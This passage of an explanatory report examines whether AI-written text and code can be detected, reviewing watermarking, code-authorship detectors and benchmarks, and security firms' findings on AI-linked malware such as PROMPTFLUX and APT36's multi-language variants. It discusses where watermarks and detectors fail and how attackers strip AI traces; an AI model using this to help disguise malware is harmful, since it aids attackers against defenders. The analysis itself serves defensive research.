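Similar wording probably helps a provider detect misuse less than the requests and account data do. A marketing department may legitimately ask for 50 versions of an email, and they would resemble each other much as a criminal's would. The content of the request distinguishes the criminal, and information such as a shared payment card connects several accounts to one criminal. Wording can help find accounts that share no such details, for example when two of them paste in the same unusual instructions. That repetition comes from the person typing the requests, not from the model.

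Providers could also search their records for a suspicious text. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a detector that stores a model's outputs in a database and looks for one similar in meaning to the text in question. It doesn't depend on the model having a recognizable style, because it compares the text with specific earlier outputs. They warn that storing users' conversations could create serious privacy problems. A match also shows only that the model produced something similar, so an honest email could match if its author had asked the model to correct it.

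A provider can also make a model's outputs alike on purpose by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, as the model writes. In one design that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, the preceding token determines which possible next tokens are on a "green" list, and the software makes the model favor them. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, a 200-token human text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 150 would be very unlikely to occur by accident. As in the coin example, the detector combines many weak clues, but here they all come from one text. On news articles, this design caught 99.8% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones.

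A watermark identifies text from a particular model, so it would mark honest users' emails as well as criminals'. Sadasivan and colleagues add that watermarks would prevent misuse only if all the major providers used them, since an attacker could otherwise choose a model without one. Providers' records have a similar gap, because a company can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

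## Does recognizing AI-written code help identify malicious code?

A company that runs a model can check its records of what the model wrote, but most defenders have only the program. Recognizing AI-written code can help them find malicious code only if their detector works on unfamiliar code and AI writes a larger share of malicious programs than of harmless ones. Current detectors mostly fail on unfamiliar code, and the second condition is harder to meet as more legitimate programmers use AI.

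### Detectors on unfamiliar code

For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled about two million programs in nine languages, some written by people and the rest written or rewritten by 77 models from 11 families. In the main task, the researchers trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on a million programs, including some in other languages, research code and general-purpose software.

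They scored the detectors with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a detector's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of AI-written programs that it flags). F1 is high only if both are high. They calculated it separately for AI code and human code and averaged the results, so a detector couldn't score well by always giving the more common answer.

The published baseline scores imply that about 22% of the test programs were AI-written. Guessing by coin flip would give an F1 of 0.31 for AI code and 0.61 for human code, an average of 0.46. Every trained detector scored lower. The best, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, scored 0.43, and six neural networks scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Six of the simpler classifiers scored exactly 0.18, the score for calling every program AI-written. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, scored 0.45. Human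 code is predictable too, because it has to follow rigid syntax.

The table shows the average score across detectors in four situations.

| Programming language | Kind of program | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Same as in training | 0.63 |
| New | Same as in training | 0.42 |
| Same as in training | New | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

Detection scores fell much more on a new kind of program than on a new programming language. Orel and colleagues found that the neural networks relied heavily on the standard templates of competitive programming, which are little help in identifying who wrote a web server. Malicious programs would be another unfamiliar kind of code for these detectors.

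The errors were also mostly false positives. Every detector wrongly flagged some of the same human-written programs, but at least one detector caught each AI-written program. The misjudged human programs were unlike the human examples the detectors had trained on, and the researchers found no consistent signs of AI style when they read them.

### A contest with similar data

Task 13 of SemEval-2026, a public contest, used closely related data. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that their detector's F1 fell from 0.99 on its training data to 0.35 on unseen languages and domains. There it caught 88% of the AI-written programs, but only 22% of the programs it flagged were AI-written. If the test set had the same mix of human and AI code as the larger benchmark, flagging programs at random would have been correct just as often.

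The threshold was part of the problem. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes a detector that scored 0.48 when it flagged every program it rated more likely AI-written than human-written. When it flagged only programs it rated 100% certain to be AI-written, it scored 0.70 and placed tenth among 81 entries. A defender wouldn't know which threshold to use without labeled examples of the code they screen. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, placed sixth with 0.74.

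*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a score of 0.845 on unfamiliar code, compared with 0.993 on code like the detector's training data. The paper's detailed figures imply that the test set had about equal numbers of human and AI programs. That can't be true of the set Subhiksha G and colleagues describe, so the two teams may have scored different samples. At 0.845, the detector still wrongly flagged 24% of human programs as AI-written.

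Scores near 100% come from narrower tests. *Detection of LLM-Generated Java Code Using Discretized Nested Bigrams* (2025) reports 99% accuracy on 76,089 files, but the test covered only Java and one model, GPT-4o, which had rewritten programs written by humans.

### Mixed and disguised code

Orel and colleagues also had detectors sort programs into four classes: human, AI-written, hybrid and adversarial. Hybrid programs were human code that a model had rewritten or completed, and adversarial ones came from models prompted or trained to write like people. The best detector had an average F1 of 0.62, which the researchers consider far too low for practical use.

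That detector recognized 72% of the adversarial programs and mistook only 7% for human code. It did worst on the hybrid programs, labeling 58% of them entirely AI-written. This error may matter little to a defender who only wants to know whether a model was involved. Its more serious error was assigning 23% of human programs to one of the three AI classes, which is close to Chauhan and Nur's 24% and to the roughly 29% for the detector Wang and colleagues ran on popular GitHub projects.

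### Which model wrote it?

Researchers who tried to identify which model wrote a program report much better results. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, gave eight models 4,000 small tasks in C and trained a classifier on 80% of the resulting 32,000 programs. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, had 20 models attempt each of 250 more complex tasks ten times. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had four models solve 2,869 puzzles in four languages.

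| Study | Candidate models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues, C | 2 closely related | 97.6% |
| Bisztray and colleagues, C | 5 | 95.4% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues, JavaScript | 5 from one company | 95.8% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues, JavaScript | 10 | 93.6–94.6% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues, JavaScript | 20 | 86.0–88.5% |
| Guo and colleagues, code without comments | 4 | 92.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, code with comments | 4 | 98.4% |

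Two of the rows give ranges because the JavaScript paper's abstract reports higher figures than its results table.

Repeated tasks could inflate such scores, because a classifier might learn how each model solves a particular task. The 4,000 tasks in C came from only 300 templates, so some test programs were probably written for tasks much like those in training. This is less of a concern in the other two studies. Tihanyi and colleagues checked one of their classifiers on 500 programs for entirely new tasks, and its accuracy fell by only one or two points. Guo and colleagues tested their classifier only on puzzles it had not seen in training.

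### Same solution, different habits

These results are compatible with evidence that different models write similar code, such as Jangra and Muresan's finding that models tend to choose the same algorithms. Two models can choose the same algorithm and still differ consistently in how they write it.

Suppose two models always use the same algorithm but differ in five small habits, such as whether they call a variable "result" or "answer". One model follows each habit 80% of the time and the other 20%. Any single habit identifies the model 80% of the time, and the majority of the five identifies it 94% of the time if the habits are independent. A classifier could therefore tell the models apart even if their programs look very similar.

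Tihanyi and colleagues compared the similarity of programs within and between three models. The overlap in short sequences of code averaged 0.25 for programs from the same model and 0.04 for programs from different models. The scores for grammatical structure were proportionally closer, at 0.59 and 0.43. Similarity in how data moves through the program was 0.40 and 0.19, so the differences aren't limited to surface style.

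Guo and colleagues designed their classifier around this distinction. It estimates the part of a program's embedding that reflects the puzzle, which all models share, and subtracts it. On Java programs without comments, the classifier identified the model 25% of the time from the shared part alone, which is chance for four models. It identified the model 93.2% of the time from the remainder, only half a percentage point better than from the whole embedding. Solutions to easy puzzles were often harder to attribute, and the researchers suggest this is because every model writes the standard solution in nearly the same way. A short malicious script with one obvious solution might have the same problem.

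Comments were among the strongest clues to which model wrote a program. In the C study, removing them reduced one classifier's accuracy at choosing among five models from 92.7% to 85.5%. Guo and colleagues found that a classifier trained on three other languages identified the model behind a Python program 93.5% of the time with comments and 69.7% without them.

### A closed list of candidates

Attribution scores overstate how accurate classifiers would be in use because the researchers gave each classifier a closed list of candidates. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier assumes one of 20 models wrote every program. If a person or a twenty-first model wrote a program, the classifier would still name one of the 20. Suppose a classifier correctly attributes 95% of the programs written by the five models on its list, but those models wrote only half of the programs a defender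 sees. At most 48% of its answers can then be correct.

Detectors scored much lower in more open tests. Orel and colleagues asked detectors to choose among 11 model families and human authors, and the best had an average F1 of 0.33. All the detectors together averaged 0.15 for models in the training data and 0.05 for new models from the same families. The best detector attributed more than half of the programs by Google's Gemini models to Gemma, another Google family. It also labeled as human 48% of the programs by StarCoder, a model trained mainly on human-written open-source code.

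In the SemEval contest, Ispas and Nisioi placed seventh of 34 on a similar task with a score of 0.42. Plain accuracy can be misleading here. Chauhan and Nur's first system was 88.4% accurate because 88.4% of the programs were written by humans and it labeled almost everything as human-written, but its average F1 was 0.086. Giving the rare classes more weight in training raised the F1 to 0.345, so some of the difficulty came from unbalanced training data rather than from models writing alike.

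### What compiling removes

The attribution studies used source code, but according to *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), most software reaches users only in executable form. The compiler that produces this form discards comments and layout, and usually the names of local variables unless the developer keeps them for debugging. It may also reorder or merge steps. Text that the program displays and its requests to the operating system generally remain.

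The experiments on source code give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the C study, comments accounted for about seven points of accuracy. In the JavaScript study, systematically shortening names reduced accuracy among five related models from 95.8% to 90.0%. Both experiments left the program's structure intact, but compiling might change it, so compiling would probably reduce accuracy more.

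Some traces of a programmer's style survive compilation. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (2017) describes methods that identified human programmers from compiled programs, although their developers had not applied them to real malware. Bisztray and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that such methods are less accurate than those for source code but far better than chance. This evidence is about people, whose habits may be more distinctive than those of models.

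An analyst can use a decompiler to turn an executable back into C-like code, but that code reflects the decompiler's choices as well as the author's. Some recent decompilers use language models to write or improve the code, so an AI-text detector might respond to the decompiler's style even if a person wrote the original program.

Compiling matters less for scripts, which run directly from their source text, so a defender who intercepts one can see any names and comments the attacker left in it. The Lua and PowerShell programs in the experiments by Hortea et al. and Pianese et al. are scripts.

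### Little room for a watermark

A watermark, such as a surplus of "green" tokens, could in principle replace guesses about style as a way to identify AI-written code. But watermarking software can favor green tokens only where several tokens would work, and code often has few such places. After the Python words *for i in range*, the next token is almost certainly an opening parenthesis, and forcing a different one would break the program.

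Suppose a program has 200 tokens and only 20 are free, meaning the model had a real choice. About 90 of the other 180 will be green by chance. If the watermark makes 18 of the 20 free tokens green, the total is about 108, which a program without a watermark would reach about 14% of the time. Counting only the free tokens works much better, because 18 or more of them would be green by chance in only about one program in 5,000, but the detector must then know which tokens were free.

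Several methods try to find the parts of a program where the model had a choice of what to write. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of cue words to find these less predictable parts and puts the watermark there. It reports better detection than three earlier methods on a standard set of coding problems. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) trains a small model to estimate which tokens were unpredictable, so the detector doesn't need the original language model. In that paper's tests, editing the code afterward made detection less accurate for every method.

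Other researchers have changed how the watermark uses the available randomness. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) reports high detection accuracy with little loss of quality, even on predictable text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a theoretical construction that divides the output into blocks and applies one secret rule to every token in a block, so the watermark can tolerate deleted tokens.

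Homogeneity makes code harder to watermark. The more predictably a model writes a piece of code, the more likely an ordinary signature is to match its other outputs, but the fewer choices there are in which to hide a watermark's pattern.

### When everyone's code is AI-written

Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the code, and models now write much legitimate code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 29–30% of the Python functions from US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites a 2026 report that AI generates 75% of Google's new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI use in 17% of proposed code changes in the AI projects it studied. That figure is a minimum, because many uses leave no trace.

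In a hypothetical collection of a million files, 100 are malicious. AI wrote 60% of the malicious files and 30% of the harmless ones. A detector that identifies AI authorship perfectly would flag 60 malicious files and 299,970 harmless ones. A flagged file would have about a 2 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a file picked at random. The detector would also miss the 40 malicious files that people wrote.

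Bayes' rule gives the general result:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{AI})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that code is malicious by the last fraction, which here is 60%/30%, or 2. The table shows how this factor changes with the share of harmless code that AI wrote, keeping the share of malicious code that AI wrote at 60%. The last column uses a detector that catches 94% of AI-written code and wrongly flags 24% of human code, which are roughly the rates Chauhan and Nur report.

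| Harmless code written by AI | Perfect detector | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 6 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When AI writes the same share of harmless and malicious code, flagging code as AI-written doesn't help identify malicious code. At a company where AI writes 75% of the harmless code, a flagged file is slightly less likely to be malicious than the average file.

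Authorship is more informative where AI-written code is unusual, but false alarms also reduce a detector's usefulness most in those settings. Suppose a company receives scripts as email attachments, one in 1,000 is malicious, and AI wrote only 2% of the harmless ones. A flag from a perfect detector would raise the chance that a script is malicious from 0.1% to about 3%, enough to justify a closer look. A flag from the imperfect detector would raise it only to about 0.26%, because humans wrote most of the harmless scripts it flags.

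The right baseline can also vary within one organization. Wang and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 38.6% of documentation files on GitHub but only 9.7% of configuration and data files, so flagging a file as AI-written might be more informative for a configuration file. Their detector is too unreliable to confirm this. For languages such as C and Java, it found that AI code peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, then dropped to about 19% in early 2023. Some programmers already had AI coding tools by then, but false alarms could easily account for much of that peak.

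Authorship can also add to other evidence. An analyst might already think a file has a one in three chance of being malicious because of the web address it contacts. If signs of AI authorship are twice as common in malicious files as in harmless ones, finding them raises that chance to one in two. This calculation is valid only if the two clues are independent among harmless files and among malicious ones. Analysts of real attacks sometimes cite signs of AI authorship alongside evidence of what the program does.

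## What have defenders found in real attacks?

Security companies have collected hundreds of malicious files that they associate with AI, but few of these have turned up on the computers they protect. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, examines 405 of them. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, so it could check how many had reached its customers. Twelve had, and its products blocked them all.

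The other 393 were mostly demonstrations written by researchers, files that security teams had uploaded to test their own defenses, and ordinary malware that used an AI product's name. Unit 42's criteria were broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Eight of the twelve files were versions of FunkSec, ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) that several research groups believe a language model partly wrote. Unit 42's text counts seven, but its file list has eight, which is consistent with the total of twelve. Some of the other four had only a loose connection to AI, including one that Unit 42 counted because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait.

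Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". Its products caught the twelve files the way they catch other malware, by running files in a sandbox, monitoring how programs behave, and flagging unusual digital signatures or suspiciously random contents. But the company sells these products, and twelve files are weak evidence. Even if the files were independent, blocking all twelve is compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. The files belong to only five families, and blocking five out of five is compatible with a rate as low as 55%.

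The figure of twelve may also be too low. Unit 42 identified each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and appears to have searched customers' records for those hashes. Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so such a search finds only exact copies. If attackers generate a new version of their malware for each victim, the search will miss those versions. The customer records also end in June 2025, fourteen months before Unit 42 published its findings.

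### The signs that analysts look for

Analysts often suspect AI because a script has unusually thorough comments. In Zorz's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says some malicious scripts have a comment describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. She says malware authors don't normally write such comments. TechRadar's *This new PowerShell malware looks like it was written by AI* reports that the criminal group TA547 used an earlier script to launch other malware, and that this script had a precise, grammatical comment above each part. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) reports extensive comments in a script that a ransomware group left on a victim's server, along with careful error handling, accurate variable names and an unused function.

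Some scripts contain leftovers from the attacker's conversation with a chatbot. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes a script that an attacker ran on June 3, 2026 to map a company's network. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which Huntress takes as a sign that the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code ran. The attacker had also failed to replace an example server name with a real one. The script tried five ways of finding the network's central server, where Huntress would expect a person to choose one or two. It printed messages in several colors and wrote a formatted web page summarizing the data it had collected, for which Huntress saw no good reason.

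Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports similar signs in a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The script contained tutorial-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google has high confidence that the criminals behind the script used AI to find and exploit the flaw. They planned to use the flaw against many targets, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

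Kaye points out that not all code with these features comes from a model, and that describing each function is good practice in ordinary software. She also finds placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass" in malware, but lists them among the things that haven't changed in five years. The names come from example code on the internet, which malware authors copied by hand before chatbots existed and may now get through a chatbot.

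Compiled malware has no comments, so Kaye looks at the messages a program writes to its log and finds some that are uniformly structured and free of spelling mistakes. In a discussion recorded in *AI malware* (Finch, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, says it is very hard to tell whether AI wrote a compiled program but quite easy in languages such as JavaScript and C#, where more of the original code remains visible. In one case, he judged from the emojis alone which model a state-backed group had used for its malware.

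### What caught the attacks

Signs of AI authorship mostly helped analysts explain an attack afterward. In the August 2025 phishing campaign, Microsoft used its AI assistant to list five such signs, including a formulaic way of disguising the code. Its filters instead responded to the sender's odd addressing, the file type, the known phishing domain, the phishing site's tracking of visitors, and the presence of disguised code in the attachment. Microsoft had never seen this particular disguise before, but that gave the attackers little protection because the filters treated the presence of disguised code as evidence.

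An investigation by the security company Rapid7 also started with behavior, when the unusual way a user opened a file from a remote server triggered an alert. Analysts traced the activity to a server that the attacker had left exposed, and only then found that the attacker had used generative AI to help produce and test bait files in bulk.

The most widespread of Unit 42's twelve files, which posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organizations, shows why defenders combine methods. It passed the first checks because it had a valid digital signature. Software then detected that few other programs in the organization came from the same signer and that the file's contents were almost perfectly random, which suggests packing or encryption. The final verdict came from running the file in a sandbox. Unit 42 calls the signer and randomness clues "behavioral", but they describe the file rather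 than what it does, and neither depends on whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

### Attacks, prototypes and predictions

If attackers can use models to keep producing new versions of their tools, old samples may no longer help predict new ones. Huntress says the network-mapping script it found had never existed before and probably never will again in that form, so no one could have had a signature ready for it. But the same attacker also used a well-known tool for finding shared folders, and a signature for that tool could have exposed the attack.

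Several other reports concern large numbers of variants, but they mix observed attacks with experiments and forecasts. Besides IBM's, the main ones are *APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender; *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), by Google Threat Intelligence Group; and *Trust is Under Attack* (2025), by Gen, which owns the antivirus brands Norton and Avast.

| Report | Observed in use | Prototype or prediction |
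|---|---|---|
| IBM, Slopoly | One script in one ransomware attack, early 2026 | Malware that attackers write afresh for each use |
| Schipor and colleagues, APT36 | New variants daily, with several on most victims' machines | One loader that only opened the calculator |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTFLUX | No attacks | Malware that asks a model to rewrite it |
| Gen, phishing sites | 140,000 AI-generated sites in three months | None |

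Slopoly gave the ransomware group access to a server for more than a week. The script is labeled "polymorphic" in its comments, but it can't change its own code. IBM thinks the tool that produced it may give each copy different names and settings, which malware builders commonly do without AI. The group installed the script late in the attack, alongside several other ways of controlling the server, and IBM believes the group was testing it.

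PROMPTFLUX comes closer to the self-rewriting malware described in headlines. It asks Google's Gemini model for new code, and one version requests a complete rewrite every hour. But its author had disabled the function that would replace the old code, and Google judged the program unable to compromise a victim. Even a finished version would have kept some fixed parts, because each copy needed instructions for the next rewrite and a key to access Gemini. Early encrypted viruses had a similar weakness because their decryption routine stayed the same in every copy. A model provider can also cut off access, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX.

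Google lists five malware families with new AI capabilities and labels three of them as observed in operations. The Russian state group APT28 used one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from a language model while it runs, instead of containing them. Google's list includes no working example of malware that a model rewrites during an attack.

### What the variants shared

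Schipor and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of variety in real attacks. They describe a campaign that they attribute, with medium confidence, to APT36, a Pakistan-based group that targets the Indian government. The attackers used programs written in several uncommon languages, such as Crystal, Zig and Nim. Learning each language would normally take an attacker considerable time, but a language model can translate a program from one to another.

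The programs were more alike than the number of languages suggests. One, written in Zig, accepted nearly the same commands as an earlier one in Crystal, and the researchers think both came from the same design. Two programs in Rust disguised their network traffic as a web browser's in almost the same way, and two contained the same folder name from a developer's computer. A defender could have used any of these similarities to connect the programs. But they don't show that a model tends to write malware in one way, because a developer who asks any competent model to translate an existing program will get similar commands.

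The versions of FunkSec's ransomware also shared a code base. They all came from a single week in January 2025, and Unit 42 thinks that speed suggests help from a language model. They all switched off Windows security features, deleted backup copies and changed the desktop wallpaper to a ransom note. These shared steps may reflect the ransomware's purpose more than its author's habits, since deleting backups makes a victim more likely to pay.

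Kaye's observations come closest to the argument that mass production helps defenders. HUMAN Security investigates advertising fraud, in which criminals often use fake mobile apps and game sites. Campaigns that once involved tens of apps now involve hundreds, and the apps look mass-produced or share technical features. She gives no figures on how many apps a single rule would catch, or on how many honest apps have the same features. Gen's count of 140,000 phishing sites likewise doesn't show whether each site has its own design or many are copies of a few.

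Some attackers use language models to write harmless code that hides the malicious part of their malware. Google's 2026 report describes two malware families with such code, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organizations. In CANFAIL, comments label the harmless blocks as unused. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. Harmless programs rarely have a reason to do that, so the camouflage itself could help defenders detect the malware. Symantec's virus scanners in the 1990s similarly treated pointless calculations as suspicious.

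### Does variety strain defenses?

Hutchins thinks that fears of AI-generated variants are overblown. In Finch's discussion, he says that self-rewriting malware predates language models and that antivirus products already counter it by watching what programs do, so rewriting a program more often makes little difference. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a post on his site, he adds that criminals can buy polymorphism as a service, which he considers cheaper and more effective than building it with AI.

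He also argues that models' tendency to give common answers works against attackers. He tested this by asking models for malware while posing as people with different levels of skill. As a novice, he mostly got programs that didn't work. As someone with moderate knowledge, he got working malware that relied on the most common malicious techniques, which antivirus products are best at recognizing. Because this homogeneity is in what the malware does, changing names or comments would not remove it. But the test was informal, he gives no numbers, and he described it in April 2026, before the release of today's best models. He also says an expert can direct a model toward better methods and save time on the tedious parts.

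Others expect variety to cause defenders more trouble. According to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), the security company Kaspersky warns that models can rewrite malware in different programming languages, making it harder to detect and faster to deploy. Schipor and colleagues explain that security products recognize the typical patterns of programs in common languages, but many lack established behavioral patterns for Crystal and Zig. This challenges Hutchins's argument because it suggests that changing the language can affect behavioral detection as well as signatures. Schipor and colleagues nevertheless call APT36's change of approach a "technical regression" and say modern products will still detect a program when it interferes with another program or contacts a cloud service.

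The two sides disagree less about whether defenders can recognize variants than about whether recognizing them is enough. Schipor and colleagues describe a strategy of exhausting defenders with volume, called "Distributed Denial of Detection". Hutchins himself says that ransomware attacks often succeed on networks where security software raised an alert, because the organization didn't act in time. He cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they controlled to another one or to gain greater privileges. He uses this to argue for securing networks in advance, but it also suggests that extra variants could do harm by slowing defenders' response.

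Suppose a security team can review 30 alerts an hour and receives 25. A campaign with many variants adds ten more an hour, so five go unreviewed each hour. After six hours, 30 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits an hour, about twice as long as the average attacker needs. If software can identify the ten extra alerts as one family and combine them into a single alert, the team receives 26 an hour and keeps up. Similarity among the variants could therefore help defenders even if every variant already triggers an alert.

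Both sides have commercial interests. Hutchins accuses vendors of exaggerating AI attacks to sell AI defenses. His example is PromptLock, which made headlines as the first AI-powered ransomware but was a New York University research project that nobody had used in an attack. Unit 42 had also written that AI-linked campaigns seem more common in media coverage than they are. But Hutchins works for Expel, another security company, and Palo Alto Networks benefits if customers believe its existing products are sufficient. Hutchins wrote in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. That could change within months, but his argument about behavioral detection depends less on how many attackers use AI.

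### Attackers who leave no traces

Analysts usually label malware as AI-written because it contains visible traces, such as a leftover placeholder. They don't count malware as AI-written if the attacker removed the traces or the model left none, so AI malware looks rarer and clumsier than it is.

Suppose models wrote 400 of 1,000 malicious scripts, but only 100 of those 400 have visible traces of AI authorship. An analyst who relies on the traces would conclude that models wrote 10% of the scripts, when the true share is 40%. If existing defenses stop all 100 scripts with traces but only 240 of the other 300, the analyst would also conclude that defenses stop all AI-written malware, when they stop 85%. Unit 42's perfect record could overstate how well defenses work in the same way.

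Analysts can also overcount by labeling human-written scripts as AI-generated. If the analyst mislabels 5% of the 600 human-written scripts, 30 of the 130 labels are wrong. Enthusiasm for the subject can produce more obvious errors. In Finch's discussion, Hutchins describes a paper, since withdrawn, that claimed many ransomware attacks used AI and included WannaCry among them, although that attack took place in 2017.

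Some evidence of AI use doesn't depend on the style of the code. Schipor and colleagues found project data pointing to code editors with built-in AI, and PROMPTFLUX contained the requests it sent to Gemini. Google can also see what attackers ask its own models. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the group's server address and an encryption key, and this information helped Google disrupt the group's operations. These sources are also biased, because Google sees only the people who use its models, and attackers who expose their files or servers are probably less careful than average.

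Some AI-written malware may also look like ordinary software. Trend Micro, a security company, counted 114 incidents in a campaign it calls EvilAI and describes the code as AI-generated and legitimate-looking. A model trained on large amounts of ordinary software can produce the tidy structure and sensible names of a commercial product, so these features don't help distinguish malware from harmless programs.

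Estimates of how much of a whole collection is AI-written, like the one for spam, can include attackers who leave no obvious traces. But malware has no baseline as convenient as pre-ChatGPT emails, because programs vary more in language and purpose than spam does. Detectors of AI-written code also perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of program.

### Are the signs fading?

IBM expects AI-written malware to become harder to recognize. It says scripts such as Slopoly may still contain obvious giveaways, but these are much harder to find in compiled programs. In IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026), a member of the IBM team calls the mediocre quality of such malware "likely temporary", because models will improve and attackers will learn to use them better.

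IBM also predicts that easily made, disposable malware will be harder to trace to its makers. Its reasoning assumes that model outputs are homogeneous. Analysts often link attacks by finding the same custom program in each, which is good evidence when a program takes months to write. If many attackers can have a model write a similar program in an afternoon, two similar programs may have different authors.

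So far, attackers' code has continued to show signs of language model use. Analysts noticed tidy comments in TA547's script and in the 2025 phishing campaign that Microsoft reported, and Kaye still listed such comments as a sign in November 2026. Some signs also survive compiling, since Schipor and colleagues found emojis in the text inside APT36's compiled programs. But these cases show only that some attackers still leave signs, and the proportion who do could have fallen a great deal.

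Attackers could learn to avoid these signs, as scientists did with some marker words. They can read security companies' reports, and they have a stronger motive than scientists to hide their use of AI. But reviewers read what scientists write, while an attacker may not care how a script's comments look as long as the script works. The attacker behind the Huntress script left "FULLY FIXED" in its title and, about half an hour after mapping the network, still got as far as running a tool that attackers often use to copy stolen data.

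To measure whether the signs are fading, researchers would need malware from several years that wasn't selected for looking AI-made, and independent evidence of how its authors wrote it. Unit 42's 405 files can't be used for this because each was included because of a known or suspected link to AI.
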